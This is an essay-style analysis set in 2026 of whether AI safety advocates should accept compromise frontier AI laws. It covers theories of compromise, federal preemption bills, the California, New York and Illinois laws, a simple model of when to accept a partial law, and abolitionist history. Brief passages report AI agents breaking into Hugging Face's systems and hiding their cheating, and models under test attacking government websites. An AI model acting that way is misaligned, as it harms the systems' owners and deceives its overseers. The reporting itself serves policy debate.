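Margalit's main test case for judging an agreement's content is the United States Constitution, which allowed the import of enslaved people until 1808 and required states to hand over those who escaped. He asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that forming the union would help to end slavery, and how soon. He sets the limit at one generation, because he thinks nobody may sacrifice the lives of people now living to build a better world for their descendants. James Madison defended the import clause by pointing out that the previous arrangement had permitted imports forever, but Margalit finds this comparison insufficient. Still, Margalit admits that "come what may" overstates his rule against rotten compromises, because people may accept one if nothing else will prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

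No frontier AI law under discussion in 2026 was rotten in this sense. Human extinction would be worse than most inhuman regimes, but a law that fails to prevent it does not establish a regime of cruelty. An advocate could try to extend the idea by arguing that anyone who gambles with people's lives without asking them treats them as things. Even then, Margalit's exception would permit a weak law if it made the worst outcome less likely and nothing better was available.

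The best objection to Margalit's account comes from Gutmann and Thompson (2010), who point out that a compromise can satisfy his rule and still be a bad one. The rule can permit an advocate to sign almost anything without helping her decide whether she should. They also call the one-generation limit arbitrary, since refusing a deal might prolong the cruelty for even longer. This second objection is less damaging because Margalit's exception covers most such cases. A modified version of the limit is useful for AI, where the relevant period is the time people have before the danger arrives.

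### Campaigning and governing

Gutmann and Thompson worry more about the compromises that politicians fail to make. They describe two mindsets. Politicians with an uncompromising mindset stand on principle and mistrust their opponents' motives, while those with a compromising mindset adapt their principles to what they can achieve and respect their opponents enough to negotiate in good faith.

Election campaigns reward the uncompromising mindset. To show why, Gutmann and Thompson imagine Barack Obama announcing during his 2008 presidential campaign which parts of his health plan he would trade away. He would have inspired fewer supporters and blurred the difference between himself and his rivals. He would also have given up bargaining power before anyone had offered him anything, which would have been unfair to the people who voted for the plan. He could not have known what to offer, because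 few people foresaw that abortion would become one of the main obstacles to the bill.

Governing requires a willingness to compromise, because almost no major law passes without concessions. In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Democrats who wanted to close loopholes for the wealthy agreed to cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent. Republicans who wanted lower rates agreed to abolish $30 billion a year in deductions. The result matched nobody's principles, but supporters on both sides thought it better than the old system. If politicians keep campaigning after the election, laws like this fail and the existing system stays in place.

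Gutmann and Thompson think protest movements have an essential place in democracy, and that without people who refuse to compromise there would be nothing to compromise about. People known for firmness can still make deals. Senator Edward Kennedy was known for standing on principle, so when he accepted a compromise, he could credibly tell his allies that it was the best available. He also protected colleagues whom supporters might otherwise have accused of selling out.

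The weak point of this account is its standard of comparison. Gutmann and Thompson tell legislators to ask whether a compromise improves on the status quo. They acknowledge that some improvements block further progress, but they distrust anyone who rejects a deal in the hope of a better one. They argue that such hopes are usually partisan and that the rejection makes the next negotiation harder. This warning is fair for tax reform, where a bad system can last for decades without becoming much worse. It is less helpful for AI, because both the danger and the public's view of it can change within months. An advocate may reasonably think a law is better than nothing and still refuse it because it would prevent a much better law next year.

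### Whether disagreement is a reason to compromise

In their work on abortion, Gutmann and Thompson also argued that people who disagree reasonably about morality owe one another some accommodation. May rejects this. He imagines a politician called Jane who has correctly identified the best policy on abortion, and whose party has just won enough votes to enact it. Her opponents are sincere and reasonable, but May argues that this gives her no reason to weaken the policy.

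May argues that Jane need not make concessions just because she might be wrong, since the compromise might be wrong too, and splitting the difference between two uncertain positions does not produce a safer one. She can respect her opponents without making concessions by answering their arguments carefully and working with them on other matters. She can also include them in the debate without putting their views into law. A policy can share benefits and burdens fairly even if some reasonable people reject it.

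May also shows how easily a concession of this kind can be empty. Gutmann and Thompson had suggested paying for poor women's abortions only from taxes that supporters of abortion rights had set aside for this. But opponents' taxes would then have to cover whatever that money would otherwise have paid for, so opponents would still subsidise abortion indirectly.

May thinks the only good reasons to compromise are pragmatic. A politician may lack the votes, for example, or the conflict may be about to turn violent. He says these are sometimes the weightiest moral reasons a politician has, but they do not make the compromise acceptable in itself. If abolitionists could not have stopped the slavery compromises of 1820 and 1850, he thinks the compromises were unavoidable, but that this did not make them right. Walzer said something similar about dirty hands.

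Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, objects that disagreement can change which policy is best. He distinguishes the policy that would be best if everyone accepted it from the policy that is best given all moral considerations, including the fact that many people reject it. If imposing the first policy would violate people's right to consent, a compromise may be better overall, even for someone with the power to refuse it. *What does morality require when we disagree?* similarly argues that people in a democracy have a moral reason to accept votes they lose, which they could not have unless disagreement sometimes affected what it is right to do.

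May would answer that respecting the vote requires only winning it fairly, not making concessions afterward. If a ban on superintelligence passed narrowly, on May's view its supporters would owe the losing side only a fair hearing, whereas on Kappel's they might also owe it a date for reviewing the ban, even if they had the votes to refuse one. Advocates of a halt were nowhere near a majority in 2026, so they had strong pragmatic reasons to compromise and did not need to settle the dispute.

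### Four questions about a bill

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a bill that offers less than an advocate wants.

One test of a compromise is whether it authorises the harm. A law that makes companies report on dangerous work doesn't change whether that work is legal, whereas a licence gives a company the state's permission to do it. Someone who thinks nobody has the right to build superintelligence could support the reporting law in good conscience but would have to oppose a law that licensed building it. Someone who cares only about the level of risk might prefer licensing if she expected the regulator to refuse most applications.

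One test of a compromise is whether it bars later action, as a bill can do by overriding state laws or denying a regulator the power to tighten the rules. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would forestall stronger regulation at a time when Congress seemed unusually open to it. An expiry date reduces the harm, but only if it comes early enough. A three-year bar may matter little to someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 but be unacceptable to someone who expects it in 2028.

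**Does the compromise bind the advocate to silence?** An advocate who compromises has not changed her mind, so asking her to call the law sufficient is asking her to deceive the public, which Leahy and Gabe accused moderates of doing. A promise to stop campaigning for a few years is more honest, but she may give up more by making it than by conceding any clause in the bill. May thinks people should keep the bargains they make, so the advocate should weigh that loss before she agrees.

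**Does it burden people who had no say?** At Munich, Britain and France compromised at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which had no part in the agreement. Every American AI law affects foreigners who cannot vote for Congress, so such a burden is not enough to rule out a bill. It matters more when negotiators gain something for themselves by shifting a risk onto outsiders, for instance by letting companies export models that failed safety tests at home.

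A bad answer to one of these questions is a drawback to weigh against what the bill achieves. Gutmann and Thompson warn against treating principles as roadblocks, and an advocate who demanded four perfect answers would never support a bill.

### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In 2026, Congress repeatedly considered a bargain in which the federal government would regulate frontier AI and the states would lose some of their power to do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed version on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have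 regulated how people use AI.

In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined by much the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's later bill. The plans would have had to cover models that a company used only internally, including the danger that one might evade oversight. Violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day.

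The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he thought that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that this one did not.

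The draft did not authorise anything that was previously illegal, and nobody had to keep quiet about its faults, since the sponsors had published it to invite comments. Its main defect was that for three years only Congress could have strengthened the rules on development, and Congress was slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The draft also gave advocates less than it seemed to, since part of what it offered was a national version of protections that California, New York and Illinois already had. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" those states' frontier safety laws.

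Whether to accept such a deal depends on the chance of a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would fall by 1 percentage point under the state laws alone, by 1.5 under the June draft, and by 4 under a later federal law that left the states free to act. If accepting the draft meant losing the later law, refusing would be right as long as that law had more than about a 17 per cent chance of passing. If the state laws achieved nothing, the threshold would be about 38 per cent. Advocates who refuse a deal therefore need to know how much the existing laws reduce the risk, as well as how likely a better deal is.

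Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger offer. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted difficult negotiations, because senators disagreed about how far to go and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. Majority leader John Thune was running the talks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat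 Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report. AI developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

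This offer was harder to refuse. The power to stop a model is worth much more than a duty to publish a plan. Someone who thought Congress would use that power well might have given up the state laws to get it. But advocates could not tell how strong the power would be or how long states would have to refrain from regulating.

### The letter of 16 September

The coalition letter that ARI published on 16 September responded to these talks and was addressed to Thune, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. The signatories set three minimum terms. The government, not the companies, must have the power to set binding safety standards. Independent evaluation of advanced models must be compulsory, including before companies use them internally. And federal law must be a floor that states can build on. The signatories also warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for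 weaker federal standards. The third term rules out trading those laws even for stronger federal standards, which the warning alone might allow.

The twenty organisations included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the Institute for Family Studies. They had compromised with one another before asking the Senate for anything. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, signed a letter that called further protections for children who use chatbots important but left them out of the minimum terms.

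The letter did not mention a halt either, though some of its signatories wanted one. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a prohibition on superintelligence a year earlier, signed as an organisation. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed as individuals. For Bourgon, whose institute wants a halt, the terms were only a partial measure.

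He gave up little by signing. The letter did not ask Congress to approve building superintelligence, and it kept later action possible by defending the states' power to go further. It described AI's risks as "plausibly existential" and its own terms as a minimum, so he did not have to hide his view or call the terms sufficient. His signature may also have helped the coalition the way Kennedy's helped his allies. Supporters of a halt who suspected the other groups of selling out could see that one of the halt's firmest advocates had accepted the same terms.

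### The revised FRONTIER Act

By early December the bargain had changed. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were now two other serious frontier AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three overrode stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. But the FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive and set no binding federal safety standards.

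| | State laws | Safety standards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June draft** | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Large developers write and publish their own plans | Federal auditing standards |
| **Senate negotiators' draft, September** | Overrides state AI laws | Duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Senators still disagreed about who would run it |
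| **Coalition's terms, 16 September** | States may go further than federal law | Government sets binding standards | Compulsory and independent |
| **Revised FRONTIER Act, December** | Leaves stronger state laws standing | No binding federal standards | Evaluations under a new federal regulator |

The revised Act therefore met the coalition's term on state laws but fell short of its term on binding standards. A signatory could still have good reason to support it, because conceding binding standards is much safer than conceding preemption. Congress or a state could add the missing standards later, whereas preemption would have stopped the states from adding anything.

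Advocates who opposed the June draft could say that refusing had worked, since six months later they had a better offer. Gutmann and Thompson's warning about holding out looks too pessimistic in this case. But the opponents were also lucky in their timing, because the summer's AI incidents and Coxon's resignation did much to change what politicians would support. The better offer was also still only a bill, and it still lacked support from people who wanted a single national rulebook. In the meantime, frontier developers had none of the federal duties that even the June draft would have imposed.

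## Whether partial AI laws lead to stronger ones

A signatory who backs the revised FRONTIER Act despite its missing safety standards is relying on Congress or a state to add them later. Some advocates expect this because they think a partial law makes a stronger one easier to pass. In their view, it provides the government with staff who understand AI, produces evidence about the dangers and gets companies used to outside scrutiny. Others think a partial law makes a stronger one harder to pass because it satisfies the public's demand for action, so legislators move on to other subjects and companies can say that the government already regulates them.

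A partial AI law could help a stronger one pass in some ways and hinder it in others, and an advocate needs to know which effect is larger. She also needs to know how much the partial law would achieve by itself, since a useful law may be worth having even if it gets in the way of a better one.

### When to accept a weaker law

A simple model shows how much a partial law must hinder a stronger one before it makes sense to refuse the partial law. Suppose a partial law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by *a* percentage points, and a strong law would reduce it by *b* points in total, including any reduction from the partial law. The strong law has a chance *q* of passing if advocates refuse the partial law, and *r* if they accept it.

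Refusing reduces the risk by *qb* on average. Accepting reduces it by *rb* + (1 − *r*)*a*, because the partial law remains in force if the strong one fails. Accepting is therefore better when

(1 − *r*)*a* > (*q* − *r*)*b*.

If partial laws help strong ones pass, *r* is higher than *q*, and a useful partial law is always worth accepting. If they make strong ones less likely, *r* is lower than *q*, but accepting may still be right. If *a* is 1 point, *b* is 10 points and *q* is 20 per cent, accepting is a mistake only if it pushes *r* below about 11 per cent, which would cut the strong law's chances nearly in half. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows how the answer changes with *a* and *q*, keeping *b* at 10 points.

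| Situation | *a* | *q* | Accepting is a mistake if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 point | 20% | 11% |
| Partial law achieves almost nothing | 0.1 point | 20% | 19% |
| Little time to pass a strong law | 1 point | 5% | No such level |
| Little time, and the partial law starts too late to do much | 0.1 point | 5% | 4% |

When a partial law would achieve almost nothing, an advocate loses very little by refusing it, and so has reason to refuse if it would even slightly reduce the strong law's chances. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes roughly this view of audits and reports. Someone who thinks the same law would cut the risk by 2 points or more should accept it, however it affects the strong law's chances.

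Having little time weakens the case for refusing a partial law, but also the case for accepting one. The strong law has to pass before the danger arrives, so *q* and *r* both fall as the time gets shorter. With *q* at 5 per cent, refusing is worth only half a point, and the partial law is the better choice even if it rules out a strong one completely. But a partial law is worth very little if it takes effect too late. It is also less likely to lead to a stronger law when time is short, because a new office may need years to hire experts and gather evidence.

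A partial law can also do harm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bipartisan draft of June 2026 the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If *a* is minus 1 point and the other numbers in the starting example stay the same, accepting the partial law is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the strong law from 20 per cent to more than 27 per cent.

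### What happened to SB 1047

California has the longest record for testing these ideas. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt comprehensive safety protocols before training such a model, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers and keep the ability to shut a model down in an emergency. A new state board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, set auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models.

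Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, reports that he considered it too broadly written and not properly based on risk. Critics had also complained that the computing threshold would miss smaller models that had gained worrying abilities through more efficient training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

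Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) the following June. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The new law was far weaker than the old bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for the framework's contents, so a company with lax rules can comply by publishing and following them. It creates no board and gives nobody the power to stop a company from training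 or releasing a model.

SB 53 lost several provisions as it moved through the legislature. The July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose that date to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September the sponsors had dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns. They had also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state's attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and a state department now only makes yearly recommendations about this to the legislature. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but two industry groups still opposed it, and three more wanted further changes.

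One of these concessions looked worse a year later. The sponsors had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model now has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore not cover agents that break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, unless officials decided that the agents' attempts to hide their cheating counted as this kind of deception.

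### Three state laws

New York and Illinois followed California. In late 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act in return for changes. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The three laws share the same core provisions. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that all of them cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks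 from models they use internally, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting other serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
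| **Whistleblower protection in the law** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which the main duties apply. The audit is also limited. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with its own framework and with the duties to publish and report. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the findings, but it could honestly report full compliance with a framework that permits dangerous work.

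Illinois is still the best evidence that partial laws lead to stronger ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observed that the state closely copied the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier laws. Illinois also added the audits that California had dropped nine months before, and they will begin two years earlier than California's would have. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described this as a move from transparency to verification. The legislature had little new to write, because two large states had already written the framework that auditors would check compliance with.

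New York is evidence that a partial law can also hold back a stronger one. Its legislature had passed a bill that differed substantially from the final law, and KPMG reports that the changes Hochul negotiated were meant to bring it into line with California's. Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway, but California's law gave her a respectable standard to lower it to. A partial law in one state can raise the standard in a state that would otherwise have done nothing, but it can also weaken the law in a state that was about to do more.

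The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the Illinois audits close to a national rule. The Illinois act also limits the damage a weak federal law could do, because developers may follow federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules are substantially equivalent or stricter and also require independent audits. Congress could remove that safeguard only by overriding the state law.

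### Evidence and expertise

Supporters of SB 53 never thought it would make AI safe by itself. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to build the information that later policy will need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or act too late if they wait for proof. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. The report says that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

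By December 2026 the law had begun to build expertise. The Carnegie report is a detailed guide to running such a law, and one of its writers, Michael Chen, had since joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Evidence was slower to appear. The office's first summary of incidents is not due to the legislature until 1 January 2027. In the coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September, a year after SB 53 passed, the signers still complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They said neither lawmakers nor the public had any meaningful insight into what the models could do.

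Opinion among people wary of regulation did shift. In 2025, the American Enterprise Institute argued that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three state laws and called compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This helps advocates who want to build on the state laws, since it is hard to call something a starting point and also insist on stopping there. But it could equally help someone argue that detailed rules will always be premature.

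### Whether the veto proved moderation futile

Some activists draw a harsher lesson from SB 1047. They point out that the bill was already modest. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and it mostly required the kinds of precautions that moderate safety advocates had been recommending. AI companies fought it anyway, and it failed. These activists argue that if the companies won't accept even that, they won't accept any law that makes a difference, and that advocates who make concessions to win goodwill are fooling themselves. The activists want advocates to build a mass movement and make a pause a serious option, even if the law that eventually passes is something else.

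They are right that a modest request did not win over the industry. What happened next also partly fits their account, because the bill that passed in 2025 had no board, no audits and a maximum penalty of $1 million. California's AI companies arguably got a law they could accept. That law was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and did not prevent the attack.

But the veto does not show that asking for more would have worked better. A governor who rejected SB 1047 as too broad is unlikely to have signed a pause, and the same companies would have opposed it. The activists' conclusion depends on whether a mass movement could overcome that opposition. SB 1047 had no such movement behind it, so its defeat is not evidence either way.

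The claim that companies will block every useful law also looks weaker after Illinois passed SB 315. The bill passed the legislature "with broad support" (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*) and restored one of SB 1047's main requirements. Pritzker signed it less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Someone who gave up on legislation in September 2024 would have missed all three state laws. An activist can still reply that audits of this kind achieve almost nothing, but this claim about the size of *a* no longer follows from the veto and needs its own evidence.

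SB 1047 does not vindicate advocates of small steps either. The Carnegie Endowment thought the controversy over the bill was part of why later state bills emphasized transparency more and legal liability less, which suggests that an ambitious bill can frighten legislators into asking for less. But Newsom appointed the working group because he had vetoed a bill that people cared about. If Wiener had begun with SB 53, no earlier bill would have made it look mild, and it might have lost its audits and most of its penalties even sooner.

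### Federal bills in December 2026

When he signed the Illinois act, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Five months later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI, but some of its members were proposing to go much further than Illinois had. Besides the revised FRONTIER Act, there were two new bills, which Hashim and colleagues called the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

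Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsored it, making it the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by taking actions the developers had not intended.

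The SAFE draft also gave the government's AI testing centre a power that no earlier bill had included. The centre could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An advocate of a halt would still call this a partial measure, because nothing obliges the centre to use the power, but it comes much closer to a pause than a duty to publish a plan does.

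Such limits are hard to write. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on self-improving AI without first defining it. He asked whether a company would break the rule by using a coding agent to improve its training process. The SAFE draft leaves such choices largely to the testing centre. This lets the rule change as the technology does, but a centre whose leaders dislike regulation could make the rule very weak.

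The sponsors designed the SAFE AI Act to leave room for further laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In the model, a law like this would do little to lower *r*.

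The act's main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, the delayed measures would begin at the end of 2028. Someone who expects the greatest danger before then should value the act mainly for its emergency power and should probably try to shorten the delay before asking for anything else.

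A weak measure might also have taken the place of a law. In September Gold and Wu reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was playing down his own role in favour of a "partnership" with AI companies. By the middle of October the White House and several leading companies had issued a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) described as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. If voluntary promises satisfy the demand for laws, interest in legislation should have declined, but the two strongest bills so far appeared within the next two months. This is mild evidence against the blocking hypothesis, though legislators can lose interest long after they have introduced a bill.

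### What else changed in 2026

Several events in 2026 could have produced the federal bills even without the state laws, so the sequence from SB 53 to the SAFE AI Act does not prove that one law led to the next.

Bullock dated the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the previous months, Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. The attacks by models that companies were still testing came that summer. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that some of them hit government websites in Australia and the United States. Earlier proposals had mostly concerned models on sale to the public. MacCarthy and Beier argued that these attacks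 posed a new policy problem because they happened before any customer had access to the models.

Jacob Coxon then resigned in September. Within a week, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. In their letter of 16 September, the advocates demanded a strong response, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Beyer also cited recent incidents and experts' warnings when he released the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

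Before the midterm elections, Lorica predicted that proposals to regulate frontier AI could get a more serious hearing if Democrats won at least one chamber of Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets have to start again, so the December bills are best understood as drafts for a Congress in which four of their five sponsors will be in the majority. To become law, the bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

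The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by 9 June, before the summer's attacks, Coxon's resignation and the elections, so those events cannot explain why Illinois required audits. The earlier state laws are a much better explanation, since Illinois copied so much from them. The announcement of Mythos may also have helped.

The state laws don't explain the timing of the federal bills well. The White House's first response to California's SB 53 was hostile. In December 2025, less than three months after the law passed, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit "onerous and excessive" state AI laws. Federal politicians became interested in strong safety rules only after the technology frightened them. Some of the ideas in the December bills are also older than the state laws. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,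 before opinion in Washington turned against regulation.

When the incidents made legislators in Congress want to act, they could start from the text of the state laws. All three states required published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also required outside audits. Without the advocates who had worked on those laws, Congress would probably still have taken up the subject in 2026, but with less idea of what to write.

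Congress could also copy the weaknesses of that text. California chose the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which risks a company must describe and report. Anthropic's draft federal bill used the same figures to decide how severe a model's risks had to be before the government could block it.

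## What campaigns against slavery, nuclear weapons and landmines show

Like AI safety advocates, earlier movements had to choose between a partial gain and a complete one, and historians can trace the results over decades. The oldest state law on frontier AI was only fourteen months old in December 2026, so nobody yet knew how far legislators would build on it. Some AI campaigners have taken earlier movements as models. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the British campaign against slavery gave him hope because it changed the public's mind so quickly. The organisers of an AI walkout in October 2026 preferred the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

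### The slave trade before slavery

In the 1780s British ships carried tens of thousands of captive Africans across the Atlantic every year, and British planters in the Caribbean held hundreds of thousands of people in slavery. On 22 May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. About two weeks later they discussed whether to oppose slavery itself as well. The other founders made Granville Sharp chairman but, according to a chronology by Harmer, rejected his proposal to oppose both.

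The committee feared that if it tried to end both the slave trade and slavery, it would achieve neither. Parliament clearly had the power to regulate trade, but its power over the internal affairs of the colonies was doubtful. The navy and the customs houses could stop ships, whereas nobody in London could enforce a law on a plantation. A ban on the trade would also leave the planters' existing property alone. The members still expected a ban to weaken slavery, because planters who could no longer buy captives would have to treat the people they held better, and might gradually grant them more rights.

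When opponents accused the committee of planning to free the slaves, its members could answer that they aimed only to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered much of their evidence, was sure that a campaign against slavery itself would not have succeeded for many years. But the answer was not entirely candid, because they hoped that ending the trade would bring enslaved people closer to freedom. AI safety advocates who ask for audits while hoping for a halt are in a similar position.

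The campaign against the British slave trade took twenty years to succeed. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade, but only after Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had persuaded it to add the word "gradually". The House of Lords then postponed the question. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition. His defenders reply that the Commons had rejected immediate abolition the year before and would have rejected it again. The French Revolution made any dissent look like sedition, and the campaign faltered until 1803, according to Quakers in the World's *The Quaker Five in the 1787 national Abolition Committee*.

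The abolitionists broke the deadlock by asking for even less. An act of 1806 stopped British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a way to hurt France and its allies in wartime, so members could vote for it without taking a position on the morality of the trade. The act closed a large part of the trade and left fewer merchants with a reason to defend the rest. Parliament abolished the rest in 1807, and the Commons backed the bill by 283 votes to 16.

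Slavery itself did not weaken as the committee had expected. In most of the sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people continued to outnumber births. The abolitionists founded a new society in 1823, but it asked only for better treatment and gradual emancipation. The government recommended reforms to the colonial assemblies, which mostly resisted them.

In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this approach in a pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that gradualism suited the planters because the public relaxed once it heard that reform was under way. Slave owners, she said, would never agree that the time for freedom had come. She urged people to stop buying slave-grown sugar. Men had kept women out of the movement's leadership since 1787, but by the 1820s women's societies raised much of its money. In 1830 the women's society in Birmingham threatened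 to withhold its donation unless the national society stopped calling for gradual abolition, and the national society dropped "gradual" from its name.

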